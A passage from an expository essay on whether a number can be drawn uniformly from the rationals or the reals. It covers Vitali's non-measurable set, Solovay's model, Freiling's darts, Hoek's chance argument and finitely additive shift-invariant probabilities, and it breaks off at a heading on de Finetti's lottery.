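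Simulations don't reveal a difference either. Cufaro Petroni generated 100,000 random fractions with denominators up to 100,000, and they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. The program drew from a finite set, as computers do when they produce random decimals of a fixed length. A finite set can have a uniform distribution, but it leaves out nearly all the rationals. Choosing the number of decimals at random doesn't solve this, because 1/3 has infinitely many decimals and would never come up.

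With only finite additivity, the probabilities of all the intervals don't determine the probability that a number drawn from the reals is rational. We can give the irrationals probability zero and give the rationals in each interval the probability that the length rule gives the whole interval. Every interval then has its usual probability, but the draw is rational with probability 1. This is impossible under countable additivity, because the covering proof shows that the rationals must have probability zero if each interval's probability equals its length.

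### When people name "any number"

People don't choose numbers evenly. Baird and Noma (1975), in *Psychophysical study of numbers*, gave participants only a lower limit, such as 1, 10 or 100, and asked them to produce larger numbers. Between 10 and 100 they mostly chose multiples of 10, and between 100 and 1,000 mostly multiples of 100. Multiples of 5, 50 and 500 were also popular, though less so.

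Banks and Hill (1974), in *The Apparent Magnitude of Number Scaled by Random Production*, used numbers that people produced "at random" to estimate how large numbers seem to people. The scale was roughly logarithmic from 10 to 1,000. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 10 to 100 is as wide as the range from 100 to 1,000, although the second contains about ten times as many whole numbers.

*Unravelling the small number bias* (Mingolo, Prpic and colleagues, 2025) tested two explanations for why people name small numbers more often than large ones. One is that people pay more attention to the left side of an imagined number line, where the small numbers are. The other is that they use small numbers more often in daily life.

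Anyone who names a number has to use finitely many words or digits, so the possible answers form a countably infinite set and can't all be equally likely. Most people choose whole numbers or short decimals, which are rationals with short descriptions. Their choices are more like the coin draw that favours the start of a list than a uniform draw from an interval.

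## A set with no probability: Vitali's construction and Freiling's darts

Lebesgue measure gives a probability to every set of numbers between 0 and 1 that is likely to come up in practice, but it leaves some sets out. The Italian mathematician Giuseppe Vitali constructed the first such set in 1905. No other shift-invariant probability measure can give his set a probability either.

### Vitali's construction

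We work on the circle of numbers from 0 up to but not including 1. Kozdron (2013), in *There is no uniform probability on ([0, 1], 2[0,1])*, sets out the three-step proof for statistics students.

First, we sort the numbers into groups so that two numbers are in the same group when their difference is rational. So 1/2 and 1/4 belong together, and so do 1/π and 1/π + 1/2, but 1/3 and 1/π do not. Every number is in exactly one group. Each group is countable, because shifting any one member by every rational produces all the others. There are uncountably many groups, because countably many countable groups would contain only countably many numbers.

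Second, we choose one number from each group and call the set of chosen numbers H.

Third, we shift H around the circle by every rational r from 0 up to but not including 1. No two of these copies overlap. If x were in the copies shifted by r and by s, then shifting x back by r and by s would give two members of H whose difference is rational. They would belong to the same group, and H has only one number from each group, so they would be equal and r would equal s. The copies also fill the circle, because for any x, H contains a member h of x's group, and a rational shift takes h to x.

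Now suppose H has a probability p. By shift invariance every copy has probability p too, and by countable additivity

1 = p + p + p + ...

No value of p satisfies this, for the same reason that no fair draw of a rational number exists. So H has no probability.

Every x on the circle lies in exactly one copy of H, so drawing x also selects a rational, the shift r that produced that copy. If the copies had probabilities, shift invariance would make every r equally likely, and a uniform draw from the circle would also be a fair lottery over infinitely many rationals.

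The argument needs a countably infinite number of shifted copies. Finitely many copies would not produce a contradiction, since they could share the probability equally, as two half-circles each have probability 1/2. Uncountably many would not produce one either, since each could have probability zero, as each single point on the circle does.

Every group is dense, so we could choose all the members of H from the numbers between 0 and 1/1000. H would lie inside an event of probability 1/1000, but it still wouldn't be a null set. If it were, all its copies would be null sets too, and so would the whole circle.

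### Where the axiom of choice enters

The second step chooses one number from each group without giving a rule for the choice. We can't take the smallest member, for instance, because only the group of rationals has one. If there were finitely many groups, we could name a number from each, but there are uncountably many. The step therefore relies on the axiom of choice, which states that for any collection of nonempty sets, there is a set containing one chosen member of each. The axiom guarantees that H exists but doesn't specify which numbers are in it.

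Most mathematicians accept the axiom and leave H without a probability, which Kolmogorov's axioms allow. But which sets have a probability is partly a matter of convention. Bottazzi and Katz (2025), in *History of Archimedean and Non-Archimedean Approaches to Uniform Processes*, point out that Lebesgue measure can be extended to some of the sets it leaves out while keeping countable additivity and shift invariance. No such extension can assign a measure to H.

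### Solovay's model

The other option is to keep a probability for every set and restrict the axiom of choice. The standard axioms of set theory are the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms together with choice. In *A Model of Set-Theory in Which Every Set of Reals is Lebesgue Measurable*, Solovay (1970) constructed a model, or mathematical universe, in which the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms hold and every set of reals is Lebesgue measurable. On the circle in that universe, Lebesgue measure gives every set a probability and is shift invariant and countably additive. Vitali's proof fails there because no set contains exactly one member of each group.

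Solovay's universe retains a weaker principle called dependent choice, which permits an endless sequence of choices, each of which may depend on earlier ones. This is enough for much of ordinary analysis, including the proof that Lebesgue measure is countably additive.

Solovay's construction assumes that an inaccessible cardinal can consistently exist. This is an uncountable size that can't be reached from smaller sizes, either by taking all subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. *On Regularity Properties of Sets of Reals and Inaccessible Cardinals* explains that the set theorist Saharon Shelah later proved the converse of Solovay's theorem. The assumption is therefore necessary, although Solovay had thought it probably wasn't. A weaker result doesn't need it. Bottazzi and Katz describe another of Solovay's models, in which some sets of reals may not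 be Lebesgue measurable, but Lebesgue measure can be extended to all of them while remaining countably additive and shift-invariant.

Because Solovay's universe restricts choice, the Hahn–Banach theorem, a basic tool for extending functions from a smaller space to a larger one, fails there in general. In this universe, no finitely additive probability defined on all sets of integers gives each integer probability zero. So adopting it so that the uniform distribution on the circle covers every subset rules out even a finitely additive fair lottery over the integers, at least if every set of tickets must have a probability.

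Solovay wrote, "Of course, the axiom of choice is true," and then asked whether anyone could explicitly describe a non-measurable set. Under the same assumption, he proved that the standard axioms, including choice, are consistent with the statement that every set definable from a real number is measurable. So nobody can write down a definition and prove from the standard axioms alone that it gives a non-measurable set. This is a good reason not to worry much about the sets that have no Lebesgue measure.

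### Finite additivity on the circle

If we keep the axiom of choice and give up countable additivity, every subset of the circle can have a probability. Bottazzi and Katz cite a theorem that Lebesgue measure has a finitely additive, shift-invariant extension to all subsets. Let p be the probability of H under any such extension. Any n copies of H are mutually exclusive and each has probability p, so np is at most 1 for every n, and p must be zero. The circle is then a union of countably many sets of probability zero, which finite additivity allows.

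The extension isn't unique. Different extensions give the same value to every set that has a Lebesgue measure, but they can give different values to other sets. One proof of the theorem uses Hahn–Banach, which shows that suitable values exist without determining them. Someone who accepts such an extension can say that every set has a probability, but for some sets they have no reason to prefer one number to another.

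Giving up countable additivity lets us assign a size to every set on the circle or the whole real line, but not in three dimensions. By the Banach–Tarski theorem, which also depends on the axiom of choice, one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them, using only rotations and shifts, into a ball of twice the radius. If every piece had a volume that these movements preserved, finite additivity would make the two balls equal in volume, but the second is eight times as large.

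### Freiling's two darts

Vitali's argument concerns a single draw. In *Axioms of symmetry*, Chris Freiling (1986) used two draws to give what he called a simple philosophical "proof" that the continuum hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is Georg Cantor's conjecture that every infinite set of reals is either countable or as large as the set of all reals. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen had already shown that the standard axioms can neither refute nor prove it.

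Suppose that someone has assigned a countable set f(x) to every real number x. We now throw two darts at the interval from 0 to 1, and they land at x and y. Since f(x) is countable, it has probability zero, so we expect y to miss it. But neither dart influences the other, and it shouldn't matter which we consider first, so we also expect x to miss f(y). Freiling's axiom of symmetry asserts only that, whatever the assignment, at least one pair x and y exists for which both miss. He described this as the claim that "what heuristically will happen every time, can happen", a remark quoted by Hamkins (2012), in *Is the Dream Solution of the Continuum Hypothesis Attainable?*

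If the continuum hypothesis is true, there is an assignment for which no such pair exists. With the axiom of choice, the hypothesis lets us arrange the reals in an order, different from the usual one, where each has only countably many others before it. Similarly, there are infinitely many positive integers, but only finitely many come before any one of them. Let f(x) consist of x and everything that comes before x in this order. Either the two darts hit the same point or one point comes before the other, so at least one dart is in the other's set.

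The axiom of symmetry is therefore false if the continuum hypothesis is true. Hamkins also shows that the axiom is true if the hypothesis is false, so accepting Freiling's axiom amounts to rejecting the continuum hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, some set A of reals has the smallest uncountable size and is smaller than the set of all reals. The sets assigned to members of A are all countable, so together they contain no more numbers than A does, and some real y lies outside all of them. Since f(y) is countable, it misses some member a of A. Neither a nor y is then in the set assigned to the other, as the axiom requires.

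### The standard reply

Most critics object to the step from one dart to two. In the ordinary order of the numbers, if the first dart lands at x, the chance that the second lands at a y below x is x, which averages 1/2 over all positions of the first dart. Given y instead, the chance that x is above y is 1 − y, which also averages 1/2. The two calculations agree, as they should, since they concern the same event.

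Now suppose we ask whether y comes before x in the order that the continuum hypothesis provides, instead of whether y is below x. For any fixed x, the chance is 0, because only countably many numbers come before x. For any fixed y, the chance is 1, because all but countably many numbers come after y. The overall probability that y comes before x is therefore 0 if we average over x, the first dart, but 1 if we average over y, the second.

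Fubini's theorem guarantees that two such averages agree if the set of pairs (x, y) is measurable. Here they disagree, so the set isn't measurable, and the event "y comes before x" has no probability. Each dart misses with probability 1 once we fix the position of the other, but it doesn't follow that both miss with probability 1, because the set of pairs for which a given dart misses has no probability.

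Freiling's reasoning is sound for well-behaved assignments. For example, if f(x) is the set of all numbers that differ from x by a rational, the pairs in which one dart hits the other's set form countably many line segments in the square. These segments have total area zero, so with probability 1 both darts miss, which means they land in different Vitali groups.

The philosopher Jeremy Gwiazda argued that if the darts land at different times, then under the continuum hypothesis we should expect the second to land later in the special order, because once the first has landed, only countably many numbers come before it. Easwaran (2012), in *Throwing Darts, Time, and the Infinite*, replied that conditioning on the second dart supports the opposite conclusion just as strongly. In a betting version, one number is selected on Monday and another on Friday. Easwaran observes that someone who knows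 only Monday's number should bet that Friday's comes later in the order, and someone who knows only Friday's should bet that Monday's does. A person on Wednesday who knows neither has no reason to favour either bet.

There is still something odd if the person on Wednesday will soon learn one of the two numbers. Whichever number it is, they will then be certain that the other comes later. They can foresee this but can't adopt the conclusion now, because it depends on which number they learn.

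In an email in the same thread as Easwaran's message, the mathematician Imre Leader argues that the paradox has nothing to do with the continuum hypothesis. His version uses a set A of the smallest size a non-null set can have, so every set of smaller size is null. A is ordered so that the numbers before any given member form a smaller set, and only darts that land in A count. The same puzzle then arises without any assumption about the continuum hypothesis. However, A may be non-measurable, in which case the probability of a dart landing in it is undefined, and waiting for one that does isn't an ordinary random procedure. Still, Leader's version makes it doubtful that rejecting the continuum hypothesis would remove the source of the paradox.

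### Freiling's side of it

Freiling anticipated the objection about measurability. According to Hamkins, Freiling answered that the intuition about the darts comes before measure theory. Mathematicians require measures to be countably additive because of similar intuitions about chance, so they can't dismiss the darts merely because the resulting theory doesn't cover them.

This is a fair point about where the rules came from, but the same kind of intuition proves too much. Hamkins considers a more direct argument against the continuum hypothesis, which assumes that every set of points in a square has an area and that turning the square doesn't change it. Under the continuum hypothesis, some set looks empty along every row and full along every column, which contradicts those assumptions. But anyone who accepts that every set has a size, and that moving a set leaves its size unchanged, has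 already ruled out Vitali's set, and with it the axiom of choice, so the contradiction doesn't have to mean that the continuum hypothesis is false.

Freiling wrote that once you reject the continuum hypothesis, "you are only two steps away from rejecting the axiom of choice", and he pointed out extensions of the dart intuition that contradict the axiom.

Hamkins thinks mathematicians' experience explains why the argument convinced so few of them. They have worked for decades in universes where the continuum hypothesis holds and in others where it fails, and both kinds seem perfectly good. When they learn that an apparently obvious principle rules out one kind, they stop finding the principle obvious. In his experience, teachers now present the darts mostly as a warning about non-measurable sets.

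### Hoek's argument from chance

In *Chance and the Continuum Hypothesis*, Daniel Hoek (2020) reaches Freiling's conclusion while keeping the axiom of choice. He considers a spinner that can stop at any angle, and assumes that it certainly stops at exactly one angle, that no single angle has a positive chance, that every set of angles has a chance, and that chances are countably additive. He doesn't assume that the spinner is fair, since Vitali's proof shows that it can't be fair for every set of angles. Hoek therefore gives up shift invariance, while others give up choice, countable additivity or the assumption that every set has a chance.

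A 1929 theorem of Stefan Banach and Casimir Kuratowski shows that these four assumptions contradict the continuum hypothesis. A proof based on an idea of Stanisław Ulam's uses the same order as Freiling's argument. Suppose the hypothesis is true. Then for each angle y, we can list the angles that come before it and number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let A(x, n) be the set of angles y for which x is number n in y's list.

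For a fixed x, every y that comes after x belongs to one of the sets A(x, 1), A(x, 2), A(x, 3) and so on. Only countably many angles don't come after x, so these sets have a total chance of 1. Each x therefore has at least one n for which A(x, n) has a positive chance. There are uncountably many x and only countably many n, so some n works for uncountably many x. For that n, the sets A(x, n) don't overlap, because each y has only one angle numbered n on its list. These sets would be uncountably many mutually exclusive events with positive chances, which is impossible, since at most ten of them can have a chance of 1/10 or more, at most a hundred can have 1/100 or more, and so on.

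Klappenecker states without qualification that no probability measure on all subsets of the interval gives every point probability zero. This proof shows that the claim follows from the continuum hypothesis. The standard axioms alone don't settle it if they are consistent with a type of cardinal far larger than an inaccessible one, because Solovay showed in 1971 that they are then also consistent with Hoek's assumptions.

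The argument then depends on whether every set of angles has a chance. Hoek argues that it does, using the example of a lamp that sometimes blinks when we press a button, according to some hidden random mechanism. If it blinks 81 times in a hundred presses, we conclude that the chance of a blink is about 80 percent and expect similar results in future. But if some events have no defined chance, the blink might be one of them, and we don't know what to expect from such an event. Hoek concludes that ordinary scientific inference presupposes that every event has a chance.

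But no lamp could respond to Vitali's set. If the mechanism reads finitely many digits of the angle on each run before the lamp blinks or stays dark, the angles that produce a blink form a countable union of intervals, which has a Lebesgue measure. Hoek considers a similar objection, that events without chances might all be unobservable. He replies that we don't limit our belief that emeralds are green to the emeralds we can see. He also concedes that non-measurable sets are known to be strange in other ways, which makes the generalisation riskier. This concession matters because Vitali's proof shows that some non-measurable sets, such as H, can't have a probability if chances are countably additive and respect the symmetry of the circle. We have no comparable reason to think that distant emeralds are unusual.

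Hoek may be giving up less than it first appears. The chances can still be perfectly symmetric for all Lebesgue measurable sets, so his spinner need only be biased on non-measurable sets, which no experiment can detect. He adds that no real spinner is perfectly fair anyway.

### Adopting an axiom of Freiling's in place of choice

In *A Foundation for the Core Mathematician* (2026), David Mumford and Sy-David Friedman take the second of Freiling's two steps. They propose replacing uncountable choice with a stronger version of his axiom that involves infinitely many darts. According to this axiom, for any rule that assigns a null set to each infinite sequence of dart positions, there is a sequence in which no dart lands in the null set assigned to the sequence of all the other darts.

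The axiom of choice contradicts this by a construction much like Vitali's. We group infinite sequences together when they agree from some place on, and choose one representative from each group. The rule assigns to any sequence the set of numbers that occur in its group's representative, which is countable and so null. Changing which dart we leave out alters only finitely many places in the sequence of remaining darts, so these sequences all belong to the same group and the rule assigns them the same set. The representative agrees with the remaining darts from some place on, so this set contains all but finitely many of the darts, although the dart axiom requires them to land outside it.

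Mumford and Friedman make the case against choice more vivid with a trick they credit to Persi Diaconis. Someone puts a real number in each of infinitely many boxes. A magician opens all but one and correctly names the number in the last box with a probability as close to 1 as anyone demands.

To have a 99 percent chance of being right, the magician arranges the boxes in 100 endless rows, picks one row at random and opens the other 99. For each of those, he finds the last place where the row differs from its group's representative, and he calls the largest of these places D. In the row he picked, he opens every box except number D + 1. He identifies the row's group from the later boxes and names the representative's number at place D + 1. He can be wrong only if this row's last difference from its representative comes later than every other row's, which is true of at most one of the 100 rows.

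If the numbers were independent uniform draws, the open boxes should give no information about the closed one. The trick doesn't contradict standard probability theory, because the event that the magician is right isn't measurable. Mumford and Friedman find it more reasonable to drop the axiom that makes the trick possible.

They also appeal to relativity to strengthen the case for symmetry. If two people throw their darts far enough apart and close enough together in time, no signal can pass from one throw to the other, and neither throw is first in any absolute sense. They infer that neither dart can land in the set determined by the other. Easwaran also appeals to relativity but concludes only that neither order of reasoning deserves priority, so there is no reason to expect the event to have a probability. Relativity supports treating the darts alike, but it doesn't establish that the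 two separate near-certainties combine into one.

The proposal keeps dependent choice, and Solovay's model shows that its axioms are consistent if an inaccessible cardinal is. Mumford and Friedman argue that mathematicians need uncountable choice mainly for very large spaces outside the core of the subject. In exchange, they accept that some sets lack the kind of order Freiling's argument uses, and that two infinite sets may have sizes that can't be compared. Dropping choice still wouldn't produce a uniform probability measure on the rationals, because the proof that none exists uses an explicit list of fractions and so also works in Solovay's model.

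## A number drawn from the whole real line

A uniform distribution exists between 0 and 1 because that interval has a finite length to divide by. The whole line has infinite length, and no probability measure on it gives all intervals of equal length the same probability. Unlike Vitali's argument, the proofs of this involve only intervals and don't use the axiom of choice, so restricting the axiom wouldn't make such a measure possible.

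### Two proofs that it is impossible

The real line can be divided into countably many unit intervals, such as 0 to 1, 1 to 2, and −1 to 0. Each includes its left endpoint but not its right, so every real number lies in exactly one interval. If all the intervals had the same probability p, rounding the random number down to a whole number would give a fair lottery over the integers. As with the rationals, no value of p makes the infinite sum p + p + p + ... equal to 1.

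The philosopher Chalmers concludes in *The Two-Envelope Paradox* that giving each unit interval an infinitesimal probability p wouldn't make a uniform distribution possible. The half-line from 0 upwards would have probability p + p + p + .... Every second unit interval in it should together have half of this probability, but their probabilities also add up to p + p + p + .... The total would then equal half of itself, so it would have to be zero or infinite. This reasoning assumes that an infinite sum depends only on its terms. Benci and colleagues avoid the contradiction by replacing the usual rule for infinite sums.

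Another proof uses shifts. The region outside the interval from −M to M shrinks as M runs through 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no real number belongs to all of these regions. By Kolmogorov's Axiom VI, their probabilities tend to zero, so for some M the interval from −M to M has a probability above 1/2. Shifting that interval right by 3M gives the interval from 2M to 4M, which doesn't overlap the original. The shifted interval has the same probability by shift invariance, so the two intervals together have a probability above 1.

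The proof only needs invariance under a shift by 1. If that shift leaves every probability unchanged, so does a shift by any whole number, including one larger than 2M. So no probability measure on the line is invariant under a shift by 1. The argument fails on a circle, because an arc longer than half the circle overlaps every shifted copy of itself.

The shift proof uses countable additivity only once, to show that some bounded interval has more than half the probability. The same step works for any fraction below 1, so for every probability measure on the line, some bounded interval has at least 99.9999 percent of the probability. Chalmers describes this by saying that every proper distribution must eventually "taper off".

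A wider distribution still thins out, but further from its centre. A bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of one million looks flat between 0 and 1,000. But about 95 percent of its probability lies within two million of the centre, and a number drawn from it is about 5 × 10²¹ times less likely to fall in an interval of length 1 near ten million than in one near 0.

The density doesn't have to fall towards zero. Suppose it has a spike of height 1 and width 1/2ⁿ starting at each positive whole number n, and is zero elsewhere. The total area is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, so this is a valid density. But the probability of landing between n and n + 1 is 1/2ⁿ, which does tend to zero.

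### Stretching an interval, and flipping more coins

A common suggestion is to draw a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and stretch the interval over the whole line. For example, a person could stand one metre from an endless straight wall and shine a lamp at it in a random direction, with every angle between −90 and 90 degrees equally likely. We record where the light lands, in metres to the left or right of the nearest point on the wall.

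Every real number is a possible result, and each has probability zero. But the light lands within a metre of the nearest point half the time, because it does so whenever the angle is less than 45 degrees either way. It lands between 0 and 1 with probability 1/4, and between 100 and 101 with probability about 1 in 32,000. A uniform angle therefore gives a non-uniform position, much as a uniform number in Bertrand's example can have a non-uniform square.

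No other way of stretching works either. Whatever function we apply to a uniform draw between 0 and 1, the result has a probability measure as its distribution, and both proofs show that no probability measure on the line is uniform. Every probability measure on the line can be produced this way, so a cleverer function can only give another distribution that the proofs already rule out as uniform.

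We could instead use two sequences of coin flips. One supplies the binary digits after the point, as before, and the other supplies the digits before it, starting with the ones, then the twos, the fours, the eights and so on. The digits after the point add up to a finite number because each place is worth half as much as the previous one. The places before the point double in value, so their total is finite only if the flips are all tails from some place on, which has probability zero.

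The first flip still determines whether the whole-number part is even or odd, and the first two determine its remainder when divided by 4. But no finite number of flips puts an upper limit on its size.

The procedure has to stop somewhere to produce a number. If we stop after n digits before the point, the result is uniform between 0 and 2ⁿ. If we choose n at random, by tossing another coin until it lands heads, the result has no upper limit, but the probability density falls as the numbers get larger. The two unit intervals between 0 and 2 have probability 1/3 each, the two between 2 and 4 have 1/12 each, and the four between 4 and 8 have 1/48 each.

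### Uniform draws from longer and longer intervals

For any positive n, we can draw a number uniformly from the interval between −n and n. Once n is large enough for this range to contain a given interval of length L, that interval has probability L/(2n), which tends to zero as n grows. The positive numbers have probability 1/2 for every n.

Suppose we draw from the interval between −n and 2n instead. As n increases, this interval also grows to cover the whole line, and the probability of any bounded interval again tends to zero. But the probability of drawing a positive number is now 2/3. If we draw from the interval between −n and n², that probability tends to 1.

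Moving the centre of the range by a fixed amount does not change the limiting probability, because a shift by t only adds a stretch of length t at one end and removes one at the other, while the length of the range keeps growing. Between 5 − n and 5 + n, the probability of a positive number is (n + 5)/(2n), which tends to 1/2. *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* proves this for all sets that have a length, and gives an example of a space where it fails, an endless network in which every junction has three branches. Most of the junctions within a given number of steps of the centre lie near the edge of that range, and moving the centre to a neighbouring junction changes the limiting share of one part of the network from 1/3 to 2/3.

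With either range, shifting a set doesn't change its share in the limit. Shifting a set by t changes the length it fills between −n and 2n by at most t, so its share changes by at most t/(3n), which approaches 0 as n grows. Shift invariance therefore doesn't determine the probability that the number is positive.

We could add a requirement that replacing x with −x leaves probabilities unchanged, which would settle this one at 1/2. But some sets have no limiting share even in symmetric ranges. Let A consist of the intervals from 4ᵏ up to 2 × 4ᵏ for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which are the intervals from 1 to 2, from 4 to 8, from 16 to 32, and so on. The share of the interval from 0 to N that A fills never settles down:

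| N | Share filled by A |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5/8 |
| 16 | 5/16 |
| 32 | 21/32 |
| 64 | 21/64 |

At the end of a filled interval, where N is 2 × 4ᵏ, the filled length is 1 + 4 + ... + 4ᵏ, which is about 4/3 of 4ᵏ, or 2/3 of N. N doubles over the gap that follows while the filled length stays the same, so the share drops to about 1/3. The share keeps swinging between values near 1/3 and 2/3 as N grows.

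*Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* adds a requirement that settles this case for a draw from the half-line above 0. Let C be a set with a definite limiting share, such as every second unit interval. We can copy any other set into C by closing the gaps in C, marking the other set on the resulting half-line and opening the gaps again. The copy's probability must equal the product of the two sets' probabilities, just as a third of half an interval is a sixth of it.

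For each whole number n, starting from 0, we can copy the part of A between n and n+1 into the interval from 2n to 2n+1, and again into the interval from 2n+1 to 2n+2. This gives two copies of A, each with half the probability of A. Together they form the set we get by doubling every number in A, so that set has the same probability as A. Doubling turns the intervals in A, from 1 to 2, from 4 to 8 and so on, into the intervals from 2 to 4, from 8 to 16 and so on, which are the gaps in A. So A and its gaps have equal probabilities, and since the remaining interval from 0 to 1 has probability zero, A has probability 1/2.

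The extra requirement doesn't determine a unique probability for every set. One exception is the set made up of the intervals from 2 to 4, from 16 to 256, from 65,536 to about 4.3 billion, and so on. When its numbers are written as powers of 2, the exponents fill the same intervals as A.

### A uniform measure with an infinite total

These disagreements disappear if we stop requiring the total to be 1. We can then multiply each probability by the length of the range we are drawing from. Any range that contains the interval from a to b now gives that interval the value b − a, whether the range runs from −n to n or from −n to 2n. The result is Lebesgue measure, which is shift-invariant and countably additive but gives the whole line an infinite value.

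Statisticians sometimes use the uniform measure on the real line as a prior. It gives the interval from 0 to 2 twice the weight of the interval from 0 to 1. But we can't use it to find the probability that a randomly chosen number is positive, because the positive and negative numbers each have infinite measure, and infinity divided by infinity has no definite value.

Lebesgue measure is countably additive but does not have a total of 1, while merely finitely additive probabilities have a total of 1 but are not countably additive. The two are not equivalent descriptions, even though both arise from the same sequence of uniform draws. Druilhet and Saint Loubert Bié (2019) show this in *Improper vs finitely additive distributions as limits of countably additive probabilities*, using draws from the integers 0 to n.

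We can change a uniform draw from the whole numbers up to n so that, with probability about 1/√n, it picks a number no larger than √n using any weighting we like, such as giving each number ten times the weight of the previous one. Otherwise the draw is uniform over the remaining numbers up to n. As n grows, the chance of using the special weighting tends to zero, so the merely finitely additive limits are the same as for uniform draws. But the relative probabilities of two particular numbers, such as 3 and 4, follow the special weighting for every large n. Finitely additive limits therefore describe where the probability goes as it moves out towards infinity, but not how it was spread over any bounded range.

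### Finitely additive probabilities on the whole line

If we keep a total probability of 1 but give up countable additivity, there are shift-invariant probabilities that can assign a probability to every set of real numbers. In *Why can you double a ball but not a pizza*, Wu (2024) proves this using generalised limits, which give a value even to sequences that oscillate forever.

To construct one, we label every set of positive whole numbers either large or small, following four rules. Exactly one of a set and its complement is large. Any set that contains a large set is large. The intersection of two large sets is large. All finite sets are small. The axiom of choice guarantees that such a labeling exists.

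Take a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1. Either the places where the sequence is at most 1/2 form a large set, or the places where it is above 1/2 do. We keep the corresponding half of the interval, cut it in half and repeat. These nested intervals shrink to a single number, which is the generalised limit. If the sequence has an ordinary limit, the generalised limit equals it. When we add two sequences term by term, their generalised limits add too.

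For any set of reals, take the sequence whose nth term is the share of the interval from −n to n that the set fills. For sets without a Lebesgue measure, we can use one of the finitely additive extensions of length to all sets. The set's probability is the generalised limit of this sequence. The shares of two sets that don't overlap add up, so their probabilities do too. Shifting a set by t changes its share by at most t/(2n), which tends to zero, so its probability stays the same.

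Wu uses these averages for the integers, then extends the result to every group of moves in which the order of two moves doesn't matter. Shifts of the line form such a group, but rotations of a ball don't, which is why the Banach–Tarski theorem doesn't rule out these probabilities.

Shift invariance alone determines the probability of many repeating sets. One such set contains every number that exceeds a whole number by at least 0.7 but less than 0.8. Ten copies of this set, each shifted by 0.1 from the last, cover the line without overlapping, so the set has probability 1/10. In the same way, the part left over after rounding the random number down falls in any interval between 0 and 1 with probability equal to the interval's length.

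This needn't hold for more complicated sets. *The Meaning of Means*, a textbook chapter, describes Stefan Banach's 1923 result that some finitely additive probabilities on the circle are unchanged by every rotation but disagree with Lebesgue measure on some Lebesgue-measurable sets. The part left over after rounding can have such a distribution too.

Finite additivity also limits how uniform the chances can be. Norton considers a dartboard that covers an infinite plane divided into square tiles, and requires the chances to stay the same when the tiles are rearranged. One quadrant contains enough tiles to fill three quadrants, because both collections are countably infinite, so one quadrant must have the same chance as three together. But by symmetry each of the four should have a chance of 1/4, which would give three together a chance of 3/4. Norton concludes that the chances on such a board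 are not additive, even for finitely many events.

Shift invariance requires only that a set keep the same probability when the whole set moves by one distance. With finite additivity, we can also cut a set into finitely many pieces and shift each by a different distance without changing the total probability. The contradiction arises only when we cut a set into infinitely many pieces and move them independently.

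### How many there are, and why nobody can write one down

The construction depends on which sets of whole numbers we call large. As n grows, A's share of the interval from −n to n varies between about 1/6 and 1/3, because half of the interval is negative. A has probability 1/6 if the set 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on is large, and 1/3 if the set 2, 8, 32, 128 and so on is large. Both choices follow the rules and give the positive numbers probability 1/2.

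Any weighted average of two shift-invariant probabilities is another one, so there are infinitely many. *Near actions* (2019) cites a theorem of Ching Chou which implies that there are at least as many of them as there are sets of real numbers. According to *Topological Invariant Means on Locally Compact Groups* (2021), Chou's 1970 result gives the same number even when the probabilities are defined only on measurable sets.

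Although there are many such distributions, nobody can give an explicit example. *The uniform distributions puzzle* (Lauwers, 2009) proves this for the whole numbers. The proof takes any finitely additive probability that is defined on all sets of whole numbers and gives each number probability zero, and uses it to colour every infinite set of whole numbers red or blue.

Any infinite set of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, defines a series of blocks. The first block runs from the set's first member up to but not including its second, the next from its third up to but not including its fourth, and so on. In this example, the blocks contain exactly the whole numbers in A. We colour the set red if its blocks have a combined probability above 1/2, and blue otherwise.

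Removing the first member of the set turns the gaps into blocks and the blocks into gaps. This changes the colour unless blocks and gaps both have probability 1/2. In that case the set is blue, and we can join neighbouring blocks by removing the two members at the ends of the gap between them. We can do this for either all the odd-numbered gaps or all the even-numbered ones. The gaps have a combined probability of 1/2, so at least one of these options raises the probability of the blocks above 1/2 and produces a red set. Every infinite set therefore contains an infinite subset of the opposite colour.

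The set theorist Adrian Mathias showed that no such colouring exists in Solovay's model, so the probability doesn't exist there either. The Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms with dependent choice therefore don't imply that such a probability exists. No explicit construction of one can rely on these axioms alone, because it would prove that one exists.

The result also holds for the real line. If we had a shift-invariant probability there, we could round the number's absolute value down to a whole number. Each whole number would have probability zero, because it would correspond to a bounded set of reals. The argument uses only unions of unit intervals, all of which have a Lebesgue measure, so we can't avoid the problem by leaving nonmeasurable sets without a probability, as we could with Vitali's set.

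We can write down explicit rules that cover fewer sets. The limiting share is one, and *Uniquely determined uniform probability on the natural numbers* gives another that covers A. Extending either rule to every union of unit intervals requires some form of the axiom of choice, though one weaker than the full axiom is enough.

### A number beyond every bound

Under each of these probabilities, every bounded set has probability zero. For any positive integer n, we can fit n shifted copies of a bounded interval on the line without overlap, so the interval's probability is at most 1/n. The number drawn is therefore more than a million away from zero with probability 1, and the same is true for any other bound chosen in advance. Yet the number drawn always lies within some bound, because every real number does.

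Intervals of equal length have equal probabilities, but so do intervals of different lengths. The intervals from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 1,000 both have probability zero, so these probabilities don't make the longer interval a thousand times as likely as the shorter one.

We can recover the comparison by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of calculating them by division. Pruss (2020), in *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries*, shows that, given the axiom of choice, we can assign mutually consistent, shift-invariant probabilities conditional on every nonempty set of reals. Given that the number lies between 0 and 1,000, each of the thousand unit intervals in that range has conditional probability 1/1000, because the intervals are shifted copies of one another.

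This determines what to believe after learning that the number lies between 0 and 1,000, but the probability of learning that was zero. Every bounded range has probability zero, so anyone who learns any upper limit on the number's absolute value has learned something they had given probability zero. Such cases are central to the dispute over whether it is rational to give up countable additivity.

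## A fair lottery over the integers, and whether to give up countable additivity

In what philosophers call the de Finetti lottery, there is one ticket for every positive integer, exactly one ticket wins, and every ticket has the same chance. No countably additive probability measure describes this lottery, because the tickets' equal probabilities would add up to zero or infinity instead of 1. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti thought the lottery made sense anyway, and concluded that countable additivity can't be a law of rational belief. Much of the later dispute about the axiom is about this lottery.

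### De Finetti's argument

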